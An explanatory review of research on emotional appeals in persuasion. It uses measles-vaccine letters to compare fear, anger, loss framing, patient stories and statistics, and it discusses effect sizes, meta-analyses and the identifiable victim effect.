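# Emotional appeals in persuasion: when they win agreement and when they look manipulative

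## What counts as an emotional appeal and how its effect is measured

An emotional appeal is a message that tries to change a belief or an action by arousing a feeling about the subject. Aristotle called this method pathos in *On Rhetoric*, and psychologists, communication researchers and political scientists now study it with experiments. They disagree about how much emotional appeals add to an argument and how often audiences see them as manipulative. This is partly because researchers define terms loosely and measure different things.

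The audience's feeling defines an emotional appeal. Researchers call this evoked emotion and distinguish it from expressed emotion, the feeling the speaker displays. Either can occur without the other. For example, a doctor can terrify a parent by reading out a list of complications in a flat voice.

Affective framing means wording the same content so that it evokes more feeling. For example, "Vaccinate, and your child gains protection from measles" describes a gain, while "Don't vaccinate, and your child goes without protection from measles" describes the same choice as a loss. Most people find the second version less comfortable to read.

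An anecdote is a concrete story about one person or event that a speaker offers to support a general claim. Research papers often classify anecdotes as "narrative", a wider term that *The Impact of Narrative Strategy on Promoting HPV Vaccination among College Students* also applies to testimonials and exemplars. Persuaders mostly choose anecdotes that aren't dull, which makes it hard to tell whether a story worked through feeling or simply because it was concrete.

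### One message, four versions

Suppose a health authority wants parents to have their children vaccinated against measles, and drafts its letter in four ways:

- Statistics: "Two doses of the vaccine prevent about 97 of every 100 measles cases."
- One patient's story: "Leo was two and had missed his vaccination when he caught measles. He spent nine days in hospital, and his mother slept in a chair by the bed."
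- Fear: "Measles can make your child's brain swell. It can kill. One cough at playgroup is enough to pass it on. The vaccine stops it."
- Guilt with a command: "If your child gives measles to a newborn, you will have let it happen. You must book the appointment today."

Unlike the statistics letter, the guilt letter both reproaches the reader and contains the phrase "you must". That phrase is freedom-threatening language, meaning wording that implies the reader has no choice. Such wording can provoke reactance, a mix of anger and counter-arguing. If the letter fails, the reproach or the command may be the cause, and finding out which would require a fifth letter that keeps the guilt but drops the command.

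In *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014) report a 2011 experiment that randomly assigned 1,759 American parents to read one of four messages or a control text about the costs and benefits of feeding birds. The four messages were a correction of the myth that vaccines cause autism, a plain text on the dangers of measles, mumps and rubella, a mother's account of her infant son in hospital with measles, and a page with photographs of sick children. None of them raised parents' intention to vaccinate a future child.

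That design replaced the facts with a story. Okuhara, Ishikawa and colleagues (2018), in *Persuasiveness of Statistics and Patients' and Mothers' Narratives*, added stories to the facts instead. They assigned 1,432 Japanese mothers to read statistics about the human papillomavirus vaccine, similar statistics plus a cancer patient's story, statistics plus the story of a patient's mother, or a control text. A story can be a poor substitute for statistics and still be a useful addition to them, so the two designs answer different questions.

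### What a study can measure

A parent who reads one of the letters may form a better or worse opinion of the speaker, in this case the health authority. The parent may also form an opinion of the message, which includes perceived manipulation, the judgement that the speaker is trying to influence the audience by unfair means. Whether the means really are unfair is a philosophical question, and the audience can get it wrong. The letter may also affect the parent's attitude to the claim that the vaccine is safe and worth having, their intention to vaccinate, and their behaviour, as shown by the child's vaccination record.

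Researchers often measure people's opinion of a message instead of its effect on them because opinions are easy to collect. In *The doctor knows or the evidence shows*, a survey experiment on COVID-19 vaccines for children, parents rated statements such as "This quote will be effective in encouraging parents to get their children vaccinated". A parent who had already booked the appointment can agree with that statement without the message having changed their decision.

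A message can correct a belief and still weaken the intention to act on it. Nyhan and colleagues tested a correction of the myth that vaccines cause autism. Among the third of parents with the least favourable view of vaccines, it cut strong agreement with the myth from 8.9% to 5.1%, but the share "very likely" to vaccinate a future child also fell, from 70% to 45%. If the study had measured only beliefs, the message would have seemed successful. The researchers suspect that these parents, though they accepted the correction, defended their view by recalling other worries.

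Splits like this may be uncommon when the only question is which of two messages works better. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* draws on 317 studies of 22 kinds of message variation and finds that the relative effectiveness of messages was strikingly similar whether measured by attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Intentions also partly predict what individuals do. In *Video-based messages to reduce COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy and nudge vaccination intentions*, Jensen, Ayers and Koskan (2022) found that stated intention predicted who later got vaccinated. But many people don't act on their intentions, so a rise in intention is a weaker result than an equal rise in vaccinations.

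### A weaker effect, no effect and a backfire

An emotional message backfires when it leaves the audience further from the speaker's view than no message would have. People often use the word more loosely, for an emotional message that only did worse than a calmer one. The invented figures below give the share of parents who intend to book an appointment after the statistics letter, after the guilt letter, and after no letter.

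| Invented case | No message | Statistics | Guilt with a command | Guilt against no message | Result for guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% | 64% | +4 points | Weaker effect |
| B | 64% | 70% | 64% | 0 | No effect |
| C | 68% | 70% | 64% | −4 points | Backfire |

The statistics letter scores 70% and the guilt letter 64% in every row. An experimenter who sent out only those two letters could conclude that guilt did six points worse than statistics, but couldn't tell whether the guilt letter won parents over or drove them away. That depends on the first column, which the experimenter doesn't have.

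Studies frequently omit a no-message control group, often for good reasons. *Testing Theory-Enhanced Messaging to Promote COVID-19 Vaccination* reports a trial run in the United States in spring 2024, in which every participant received one of three kinds of message. Four weeks later, 1.6%, 0.9% and 1.3% of the groups had taken the vaccine. The trial could show that the two newer approaches did not meaningfully beat standard public health messaging, but not whether standard messaging worked better than no message.

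O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, draw the same distinction. A small difference between two messages doesn't show how well either one works, because two excellent messages will also differ very little. They therefore excluded from their review Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many experiments) of fear appeals, which had mixed comparisons with no message and comparisons with a milder message.

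Researchers also count a rise above the starting level as a backfire, but comparing the same people before and after a message, without a control group, is risky when opinions drift by themselves. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, surveyed 380 people in Britain before a message, just after it and a week later. The control group's vaccine worries fell even though it read two fact sheets on healthcare safety that had nothing to do with vaccines. Right after reading, 20% of the control group scored as more misinformed than before, against about 15% of those who had seen a fear appeal with photographs of sick children. Without the control group, it would look as though the photographs had backfired on that 15%. On average the fear appeal did not backfire on any measure, though with roughly 75 people per group the study could have missed a small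 effect.

### Reading an effect size

Studies use different questionnaires, and a half-point gain on a five-point scale is not the same as a half-point gain on a nine-point one. An effect size puts results into common units. The most common one in this field is d, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average. If readers of a letter average 5.29 on an attitude scale, non-readers average 5.00, and the standard deviation is 1, then d = 0.29.

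Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, recommends expressing an effect size as the chance that a random person from one group scores higher than a random person from the other, which people can understand without knowing statistics. For d = 0.29, if we pair readers and non-readers at random and subtract the non-reader's score from the reader's, the difference averages 0.29 standard deviations. These differences spread more widely than single scores, by a factor of √2 (about 1.41), because both people's scores vary. Dividing 0.29 by 1.41 gives 0.205, and on a normal (bell-shaped) curve whose average is 0.205 standard deviations above zero, about 58% of cases are above zero. So the reader scores higher in about 58 pairs out of 100, compared with 50 if the message had no effect. This does not mean that the letter persuaded 58% of its readers.

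The correlation r expresses the same result as the strength of the link between having read the letter and the score, from 0 for no link to 1 for a perfect one. With two groups of equal size,

r = d / √(d² + 4) = 0.29 / √4.084 ≈ 0.14.

Squaring r gives the share of the variation in scores associated with having read the letter, which is about 2% when r = .14. An r of .14 and a d of 0.29 describe effects of the same size, though a reader who sees them in different papers may think the second is twice as large.

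Hedges' g is d corrected for small samples, where d tends to be too high. With 20 people in total, the correction lowers a d of 0.29 to about 0.28. With several hundred, the correction is too small to show after rounding.

For yes-or-no outcomes, percentage points are plainer. Nyhan and colleagues estimated that, among the parents least favourable to vaccines, the story of the sick infant raised the share who thought serious side effects "very likely" from 7.7% to 13.8%. That is a rise of 6.1 percentage points. It is also a rise of nearly 80% on the starting figure, which sounds far more dramatic. (It is a backfire as well, on that one belief, in a message meant to promote the vaccine.)

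Researchers commonly call an effect size (d) of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but Lakens warns that these labels are arbitrary and that a d of 0.1 would matter a great deal if the outcome were suicide. Comparing an effect with those found in similar research is more useful. O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that message writers face, such as whether to tell a story or whether to stress gains or losses, and found that the average difference between versions was typically about r = .10. That equals a d of 0.20, which means that if we paired people at random, one from each version's audience, the person who saw the more persuasive version would be the more persuaded in about 56 pairs out of 100. Results also varied considerably around the averages, so the version that did better overall could easily do worse in the next study.

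### What people do when they want to persuade

People seem to use emotional language without much thought when they try to persuade. In *Persuasion, Emotion, and Language*, Rocklage, Rucker and Nordgren (2018) studied the writers of persuasive messages rather than their readers. They scored each writer's words with a lexicon of evaluative words that volunteers had rated, on a scale up to 9, for the emotion they imply. "Wonderful" scores 6.98 and "perfect" only 4.72, although "perfect" is if anything the more positive word, so the measure captures how much emotion the writer expresses rather than how positive the words are.

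In the first experiment, 1,285 people wrote a five-star review of one of 20 products. Some were told to persuade the reader to buy, and others only to describe the product's good points. The persuaders' words averaged 5.48 for emotion, compared with 5.38 for the others and 5.37 in real Amazon reviews of the same products. The difference between the two groups was very small and only just reached statistical significance.

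In the next experiment, 288 participants listed adjectives for a novel they had liked while holding either a two-digit or an eight-digit number in memory. Some would earn a dollar each time a later participant chose their book. This incentive raised the emotion score from 4.71 to 5.06, and the longer number made no detectable difference to the increase. Another 296 people described a book they disliked, and having a reason to warn readers off it raised the score from 3.84 to 4.45, again whether the memory task was easy or hard. Rocklage and colleagues take this as a sign that the shift is largely automatic. But samples of this size could hide a modest influence of the memory task, so it is perhaps safer to say that the shift takes little effort.

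The fourth experiment, which had 781 participants and a preregistered analysis plan, varied the audience. People recommended a restaurant to nobody in particular, to a group of artists, or to scientists and mathematicians in a fictitious "Society for Applied Rationality and Mathematics". Participants in a separate pretest had firmly said that rational appeals would work better on such a society, but the persuaders still used emotional words. Their recommendations scored 4.18 for emotionality, compared with 4.17 for those with no named audience, 4.26 for those written to the artists, and 3.97 for descriptions by people asked only to describe the restaurant's good points.

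The paper reports d = 0.11 for the difference between 4.17 and 3.97. However, the accompanying test result (t = 2.18, with 380 people) gives a d of about 0.22. The same result expressed as r is 0.11, so the paper probably mislabeled an r as d.

The last experiment timed 149 people as they judged whether they associated each word with persuasion. They said yes faster to more emotional words. None of the five experiments tested whether emotional wording persuaded anyone.

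One view is that writers are right to use emotion, because it moves people whom argument alone would not. A second is that audiences have persuasion knowledge, so they recognise the tactic and resist it or think less of the speaker. A third is that most of the persuasive effect comes from the facts, and the emotional wording around them adds little.

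## The view that emotion persuades: fear, anger and the framing of losses

Defenders of the first view can accept that facts matter and that feeling is no better than reason, but they point out that a fact often changes nothing until the reader sees it as their own concern. A parent may know that measles is dangerous in much the same way they know that lightning is, and never book a vaccination appointment.

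### How a feeling could change a belief

If this parent opens the fear version of the letter while making dinner, the fear could matter before they weigh any argument, because it affects what they pay attention to. *Meta-Analysis of Anger and Persuasion* (Walter, Tukachinsky and colleagues, 2018) describes emotions as responses that turn a person's attention to whatever may have consequences for them. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (Limbu and Huhmann, 2024) cites an experiment in which people who saw a frightening picture in a flyer about the human papillomavirus vaccine remembered the message better.

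Fear also marks the subject as important. Psychologists trace emotions to appraisals, which are quick judgements of what a situation means for a person's goals. People get angry when they judge that someone is blocking a goal without good reason, and frightened when they judge that something they value is in danger. So a parent who feels frightened has already taken the letter to be about their own child, whereas they could read a table of infection rates without making that connection.

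The feeling may then change the parent's estimate of the risk. Limbu and Huhmann conclude that fear appeals in vaccine campaigns generally raise that estimate. Other unpleasant emotions don't necessarily do the same. According to Walter and colleagues, anger gives people a sense of certainty and control, which makes them more optimistic. A letter that made parents angry about a closed clinic might leave them less worried about measles.

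Emotions also prepare the body to act. Anger shifts blood from the gut to the muscles and makes people alert and determined. Someone in that state wants to act, and a persuader can suggest what to do.

Emotional appeals can work even when people read carefully. In experiments that Walter and colleagues cite, people angry about domestic terrorism read a related policy story more carefully than people frightened of it, and angry participants were more likely than those in a neutral mood to tell strong arguments from weak ones.

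### The extended parallel process model

A frightened parent can also get rid of the fear by putting the letter in a drawer. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, a theory of when people act on a frightening message and when they shut it out. Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021), in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, trace the model to several older theories of fear and health.

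In the model, readers first judge how bad the threat is (severity) and how likely it is to reach them (susceptibility). They lose interest if the threat seems slight. If it seems serious, they become frightened and then judge whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). The fear letter covers three of these four judgements.

| Judgement | The parent's question | Wording in the fear letter |
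|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad would it be? | "Measles can make your child's brain swell. It can kill." |
| Susceptibility | Could my child catch it? | "One cough at playgroup is enough to pass it on." |
| Response efficacy | Does the vaccine work? | "The vaccine stops it." |
| Self-efficacy | Can I get this done? | None |

A parent who believes that the vaccine works and that they can get an appointment deals with the danger by booking one, a response Witte called danger control. A parent who doubts either point turns to fear control, dealing with the fear instead, perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding that the health authority exaggerates. The same letter could therefore persuade one parent and harden another's resistance. Adding the clinic's phone number and Saturday opening hours might help someone who can't easily leave work, but it would do little for a parent who distrusts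 vaccines and so doesn't believe "The vaccine stops it."

Early evidence fitted the model. In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, Witte and Allen (2000) found the most behaviour change when strong fear was combined with high efficacy, and the most defensiveness when it was combined with low efficacy.

Later results fit the model less well. Moussaoui and colleagues adapted a Red Cross online course on preventing illnesses such as heart disease and cancer, and tested it on 230 people, mostly in Mexico. One group saw only videos about the harm done by habits such as smoking. The other two also received practical advice on changing their habits, either before or after the videos. The researchers detected no difference between the groups in intention to change, but they had chosen a sample size to detect a medium-sized effect and could have missed a smaller one. They also cite a four-country study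 in which smokers who felt more reactance to cigarette warnings were slightly more likely to try to quit. People may be able to resent a warning and still act on it, which doesn't fit easily with the model's sharp division between danger control and fear control.

### The largest test of fear appeals

The best evidence that emotion persuades comes from *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), which pooled 248 separate samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 people in total. Each experiment compared a frightening message with a milder message, a neutral one or none. The researchers combined whichever of attitudes, intentions and behaviour each study had measured into a single score.

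The average effect was d = 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from 0.22 to 0.35. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the more frightening message would be more persuaded about 58 times in 100.

The meta-analysis found a modest effect, with a d of 0.29. By the formula the researchers used to convert between measures, that multiplies the odds of acting by about 1.7. If 50 parents in 100 would have booked anyway, the appeal would raise that to about 63, and if only 10 would have booked, to about 16. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that a fear appeal "more than doubles the probability of change", which the meta-analysis doesn't support. Albarracín also said that the effect is small and that fear appeals are no panacea.

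Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.43 when they included an efficacy statement, which assures the audience that the action works or that they can manage it, and 0.21 when they did not. Messages that recommended a single action, such as getting vaccinated, also averaged 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages that recommended repeated action, such as exercising. Effects were somewhat larger in samples with more women. A measles letter that says the vaccine works and asks for one appointment is therefore close to the best case for a fear appeal. However, nobody randomly assigned the recommended action across these studies, and messages about vaccination may differ from messages about exercise in other ways.

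One old theory holds that too much fear makes a message less persuasive, because very frightened people turn away from it. A rival theory holds that persuasion keeps rising with fear. To test them, Tannenbaum and colleagues used only the 21 samples in which experimenters had compared at least three levels of frightening content. High and moderate fear were about equally persuasive on average (d = −0.05). The researchers suggest that the benefit of fear levels off beyond a certain point. But the interval around the average difference runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so going from moderate to high fear could reduce persuasion by as much as a typical fear appeal increases it, or add nearly as much again.

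Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. Their average effect was positive even without an efficacy statement, which counts against the claim that frightening people without offering a remedy drives them away.

The meta-analysis can't establish that fear itself persuaded people. The researchers sorted messages by how frightening the content was, and only 71 of the 248 samples included a measure of how frightened people felt. In those 71, the appeals raised fear by one standard deviation. But "It can kill" is information as well as a source of fear, and a parent might act on it calmly. In the 17 samples where the frightening message stressed neither severity nor susceptibility more than the comparison message did, the average effect was only 0.12, and the interval included zero. That is a small group of studies, but the result leaves open the possibility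 that information about the danger accounted for much of the persuasion.

Research on road safety also suggests that messages can frighten drivers without clearly persuading them. Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013), in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, found that threatening messages strongly raised fear (r = .64). But in the 27 driving-safety samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled, the average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was 0.11, with an interval that included zero.

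### The critics' case and the replies

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, think that pooling so many studies answers the wrong question. If fear works only on people who feel able to act, the proper test is an experiment that varies threat and efficacy independently and measures behaviour. They found six such experiments, in which threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31). They conclude that campaigners should use threats only after pilot studies show that their material raises efficacy.

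But efficacy, too, changed behaviour only when threat was high (d = 0.71), so their result doesn't show that fear is useless. This suggests that telling calm people they can protect themselves achieves little, which is roughly what a defender of fear appeals would say.

Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018), in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, argued that fear appeals, such as the graphic pictures on cigarette packs, usually fail to change health behaviour. Malouff's reply (2018), *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, reduces their argument to two steps, that no convincing experiment shows that fear works on people with low self-efficacy, and that smokers have low self-efficacy for quitting. Brewer, Hall and Noar (2018), in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings increase quitting*, answered with studies from 2016 and 2017 in which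 pictorial warnings reduced smoking. If smokers do doubt that they can quit, these results would weaken the claim that threat needs high efficacy to work.

Part of the disagreement may come from two meanings of "low efficacy". Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether a message contained an efficacy statement, while the critics' theory concerns what the audience believes. Most parents know how to make a doctor's appointment without being told, so a letter with no efficacy statement can still reach readers who feel able to act. Fear appeals could therefore work without such statements, as the larger meta-analysis found, and still fail with people who feel helpless.

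Journals may also prefer to publish successes, which would inflate any average. Tannenbaum and colleagues checked for signs of this and found none. Bigsby and Albarracín checked again in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (2022), pooling 158 comparisons of intentions and behaviour, but not attitudes, from 19,736 people. Their statistical model estimates how far a study's chance of being included depends on its p-value, then corrects the average. One version detected some bias, but the correction barely changed the estimate, which was 0.25 before and 0.24 to 0.25 after.

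That is reassuring, but it isn't an independent replication, because Albarracín worked on both meta-analyses and most of the studies in the second also appeared in the first. Most of the comparisons measured only one outcome, so an average over intentions and behaviour doesn't fully meet the critics' demand for evidence on behaviour.

Bigsby and Albarracín also asked which kind of efficacy information matters. Fear appeals that assured people that the remedy works averaged 0.35, against 0.18 for those that didn't mention whether it works. Assuring people that they could manage the action made no difference (0.29 with, 0.31 without). This goes against the extended parallel process model, in which both assurances are necessary. On this evidence, the fear letter's "The vaccine stops it" helps more than encouragement about how easy it is to book. But only 15 of the 84 manuscripts had varied both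 fear and efficacy, and only one had varied self-efficacy separately from response efficacy, so the evidence against self-efficacy is limited.

Limbu and Huhmann reviewed 54 vaccination studies. Of the 38 that tested effects on intentions, 18 found a significant benefit from fear and four found a negligible or negative effect. This tally does not necessarily contradict the more favourable meta-analyses, because a small study can easily miss a real but modest effect. Many of the experiments also compared a loss frame with a gain frame, so a null result may mean only that the two wordings worked equally well. Limbu and Huhmann list actual vaccine uptake among the outcomes that researchers have barely explored.

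### Anger changes behaviour more than opinion

Fear has attracted far more research than any other emotion in persuasion. For anger, Walter and colleagues could pool 55 effects from 6,805 people. They included only experiments that set out to make the audience angry. (Anger that the speaker displays raises separate questions about how the audience sees the speaker.)

Making people angry had no reliable effect on their attitudes (r = −.03) or intentions (r = .06), but a weak effect on their behaviour (r = .15, about the same as a d of 0.30). This is odd, because people usually intend to do something before they do it. The behaviour result only just reached significance, so it may not replicate. If it does, one explanation is that anger gets people to act on opinions they already hold. That would fit a national survey, cited by Walter and colleagues, in which anger, unlike fear, predicted the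 more demanding kinds of political participation, such as attending a rally rather than wearing a button.

Anger worked better when it arose from the subject of the message, when the arguments were strong, and when the message gave people confidence that they could do something. Reminding parents of a cancelled train before asking them to vaccinate their children, for example, would provoke anger unrelated to the request. The strength of the arguments mattered only when anger was fairly low, which suggests that mildly angry people examine what they read but stop doing so when they are furious. This gives honest persuaders a reason to prefer mild anger, though others may be tempted to provoke more.

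The meta-analysis by Walter and colleagues excluded anger that a message arouses by accident, as when a heavy guilt appeal annoys its readers. That kind of anger is the most likely to make people reject the message, so the averages describe only anger directed roughly as the persuader intended.

### Losses, gains and the feelings they arouse

Fear appeals usually add frightening content, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the feeling from that of the information. Affective framing allows a cleaner comparison because the content stays the same. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in their prospect theory that people feel a loss more strongly than missing out on an equal gain. If so, "Don't vaccinate, and your child goes without protection" should be more persuasive than the same point worded as a gain.

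*Can Emotions Capture the Elusive Gain-Loss Framing Effect?* is a meta-analysis of 25 effects from 5,772 people. Loss frames aroused more negative feeling (d = 0.22) and gain frames more positive feeling (d = 0.31). Each frame also persuaded better in studies where it aroused more of its matching feeling. This supports the idea that frames work partly through emotion, although those studies may also have differed in other ways.

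Loss frames raise negative feeling only slightly. A full fear appeal raises fear by about one standard deviation, four or five times as much, so rewording alone probably can't match the effect of a frightening message. Loss frames also don't reliably persuade better than gain frames. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies, with 21,656 participants, in which gain frames were more persuasive when the aim was to prevent disease. Emotion could still matter if hope and relief also persuade, but the finding undermines the common assumption that the most alarming wording is the most effective.

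### Emotional and factual appeals in 22 countries

Most of the research above compares more feeling with less, but a persuader may have to choose between an emotional appeal and a factual one. *The Influence of affective and cognitive appeals on persuasion outcomes* (Ng, See and Cheung, 2025) pooled 133 samples from 22 countries, with 29,338 people, to compare appeals to emotion with appeals to beliefs. The two were about equally effective in individualistic societies, where people think of themselves chiefly as separate individuals. Emotional appeals did better in collectivistic societies, where people think of themselves more as members of a group.

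Other reviews found a similar pattern. Limbu and Huhmann found that fear appeals raised vaccination intentions in 82% of the studies from non-Western countries and 35% of those from Western ones. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had an average effect of 0.47 in collectivistic countries and 0.26 in individualistic ones, but they didn't consider the difference reliable because only 29 samples came from collectivistic countries. The cause remains uncertain because countries also differ in other ways, such as how much people trust health authorities.

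For the United States and much of Europe, Ng and colleagues' result supports only a limited version of the first view. Emotional appeals persuade about as well as factual ones there, but no better. The result doesn't show what would happen if one message used both.

### What the averages can hide

Fear appeals could help most audiences and harm some, and still have an average effect of 0.29. In about 70 of Tannenbaum and colleagues' 248 samples, people who saw the more frightening message ended up further from the recommendation than the comparison group. Chance would produce many such results, since many of the samples had fewer than 60 people. Where the comparison group saw a milder message, a negative result may mean only that the milder message worked better. But the researchers attribute about 85% of the variation between samples to real differences. When they report that fear appeals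 never backfire, they mean that no type of message, action or audience they tested had an average effect reliably below zero.

One of the experiments Bigsby and Albarracín included shows how an average can conceal opposite results. Smalec and Klingle tried to persuade people with bulimia to seek help. By Bigsby and Albarracín's account, some messages assured people that asking for help would be easy, while others warned that admitting the problem to a stranger would probably be difficult. The effect of the threat was d = 1.40 with the reassuring messages and −0.60 with the discouraging ones. The average, 0.40, looks like a success but doesn't reflect the result in either group. Each figure comes from only 22 people, so the negative one could easily be due to chance, but it is what the extended parallel process model predicts.

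In nearly four-fifths of the 248 samples, researchers measured the outcome on the same day as the message, so there is less evidence about whether the effects last. Fear might fade before people act on the message, although the few studies with longer delays didn't show smaller effects overall.

Comparisons between groups also cannot show what happens within one person as fear rises. Bigsby and Albarracín point to recent studies that exposed the same people to different levels of fear. These studies found a curved relationship between fear and persuasion, whereas comparisons between groups had suggested a straight line. This gives some renewed support to the old theory that too much fear puts people off.

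Finally, a message can have effects that researchers did not think to include in the average. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which photographs of sick children increased American parents' belief in the false link between vaccines and autism.

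## The view that one person's story persuades better than numbers

The letter about Leo contains the least information of the four measles letters. It describes one child, while the statistics letter summarizes the experience of many children in a single line. Anyone who thinks the story persuades better has to explain why a parent would give one case more weight than thousands.

### How a story absorbs its readers

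Green and Brock (2000) proposed in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* that stories persuade through transportation, a state of absorption in which attention, imagery and feeling focus on the events of the story. They took the idea from the psychologist Richard Gerrig, who compared a reader to a traveller who leaves home, loses sight of parts of it and comes back somewhat changed. Someone absorbed in Leo's story may not notice a person entering the room, and may also fail to think of facts that count against the story.

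A sceptical parent can challenge the statistics letter by asking who counted the cases, or who paid for the counting. Leo's story contains no general claim to dispute, because stories tend to leave their conclusions unstated. Green and Brock add that people encounter most stories as entertainment, so they aren't wary of them, and that an absorbed reader doesn't want to stop and object. Here they draw on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who argued that people believe what they read by default and need effort to disbelieve it. Stories may also persuade in ways that have little to do with reducing resistance. Imagined events can feel like the reader's own experience, and readers may give more weight to the experiences of characters they like.

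To measure transportation, Green and Brock asked students to rate 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", for a total score from 15 to 105. Their main text, a true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl named Katie to death in a shopping mall, scored about 74. A version in which a clown blowing bubbles makes Katie giggle scored 62.

In one experiment, 69 students read a story about a murder, then went back and circled anything that seemed false. The more absorbed half circled about four passages on average, and the less absorbed half about eleven. This fits the theory that absorption makes readers less critical, but the cause could run the other way, since a reader who keeps noticing things that seem false is unlikely to become absorbed.

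A later experiment tried to change how absorbed people were in a story. About 165 students read about a starving boy and his dog, stranded on an ice floe, who resist the temptation to kill each other. Some read it normally, while others searched it for words too hard for a fourth-grade pupil. The searchers felt less absorbed (59 against 64). They also agreed less with beliefs the story implies, such as that people should lay down their lives for their best friend. On a seven-point scale, their agreement averaged 4.65, compared with 4.86 for normal readers and 4.50 for another 135 students who had read no relevant story. So the story shifted beliefs, and it shifted them more when students could become absorbed in it. But searching for hard words may also have stopped some students from following the plot. When Green and Brock adjusted for how well students recognised facts from the story,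 the difference in beliefs between the two groups of readers was no longer statistically significant, though it remained significant after an adjustment based on another measure of comprehension.

Psychologists have since applied the comparison with travel less strictly. In *Narrative Transportation*, Green and Appel (2024) describe absorption as rising and falling during a story, and cite research in which the more absorbed viewers thought more about themselves and the real world. They expect readers to become critical when a story contradicts their own experience. For example, a parent whose older child recovered easily from measles in a week may not be absorbed by the story of Leo's nine days in hospital.

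Green and Brock compared story readers with one another and with people who had read nothing relevant, but they didn't give anyone statistics to read.

### Anecdotes against statistics

Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, pooled 61 papers comparing anecdotes with statistics. Anecdotes were more influential when the threat was severe, the issue concerned health, or it affected the readers themselves, situations the researchers describe as emotionally engaging. The reverse was true when the threat was mild, the issue was unrelated to health, or it affected other people. Booth (2020), in *UTA study*, quotes Ritesh Saini, one of the researchers, as saying that people make "more fact-based decisions when choosing for others".

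A letter about measles concerns health and a serious threat, which favours Leo's story. Parents deciding about a vaccination are technically choosing for someone else, but few would feel that they are.

A later meta-analysis found almost no overall difference in persuasiveness between stories and statistics. Xu (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Effectiveness of Narrative vs. Statistical Evidence*, pooled 65 comparisons with 13,113 participants and found an average advantage for stories of r = .016, with a confidence interval that includes zero. With an advantage that size, if story readers were paired at random with statistics readers, the story reader would be the more persuaded in about 51 of 100 pairs.

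Stories could still persuade better in some situations and statistics in others, but the two reviews disagree about health. Freling and colleagues found anecdotes more persuasive on health issues, whereas Xu found no reliable difference overall. Xu did find that stories had an advantage in health messages recommending prevention, which includes vaccination. Both reviews therefore give the health authority some reason to try Leo's story, even though Nyhan and colleagues found that a similar story didn't raise parents' intention to vaccinate.

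The answer may also depend on what researchers measure. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2014), a meta-analysis of health messages, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. This is plausible, because a parent can learn whether the vaccine works from "97 of every 100" but not from Leo's story, which instead helps the parent picture what putting off the appointment might lead to. However, *Affective resistance to narrative persuasion* (Appel, 2022) summarises the same meta-analysis and reports only the difference for beliefs as significant (r = .16 in favour of statistics), so the advantage of stories for intentions may be slight.

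Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found that stories in environmental messages raised people's sense of risk and their intention to act, while the effect of statistics on attitudes depended more on the circumstances. Statistics worked better when they were about the reader's own area, and stories worked better on video.

### One named child

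Charities have long assumed that donors respond to seeing a specific person in need. The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to help one identified person than to help a larger number of people known only through statistics.

The best-known demonstration is in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). The researchers paid participants five one-dollar bills for an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. One version described food shortages affecting millions of people in several African countries. The other described Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and included her photograph. People gave an average of $2.83 after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the statistics.

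Other participants, who first read an explanation of the effect, gave $1.36 for Rokia and $1.26 for the statistical victims. Learning about the bias thus made people less generous to Rokia without making them noticeably more generous to the statistical victims. In another experiment in the same paper, Rokia's story alone raised $2.38, the story with the statistics raised $1.43, and the statistics alone raised $1.14.

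Those differences are large, and later research has mostly found smaller ones. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, pooled 41 studies and found an average effect of r = .05, or a d of about 0.10. The effect was larger when the appeal showed a photograph of a single child living in poverty, which is close to the design that made the effect famous.

Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed that collection and found signs that journals had favoured positive results. They also repeated two of the original experiments with 1,004 people online and found no identifiable victim effect. They suggest that people may be insensitive to the number of victims, giving about as much for one as for millions.

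Their participants decided how to use imaginary money, while those in 2007 had real dollar bills. Giving away imaginary money costs nothing, which may have hidden a difference. A large replication with real donations would give a clearer answer. For now, replacing statistics with a named child seems likely to have a small effect at best, and perhaps none. Even the original study measured donations rather than beliefs, and a person can donate two dollars for Rokia without changing their mind about anything.

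### What people remember a day later

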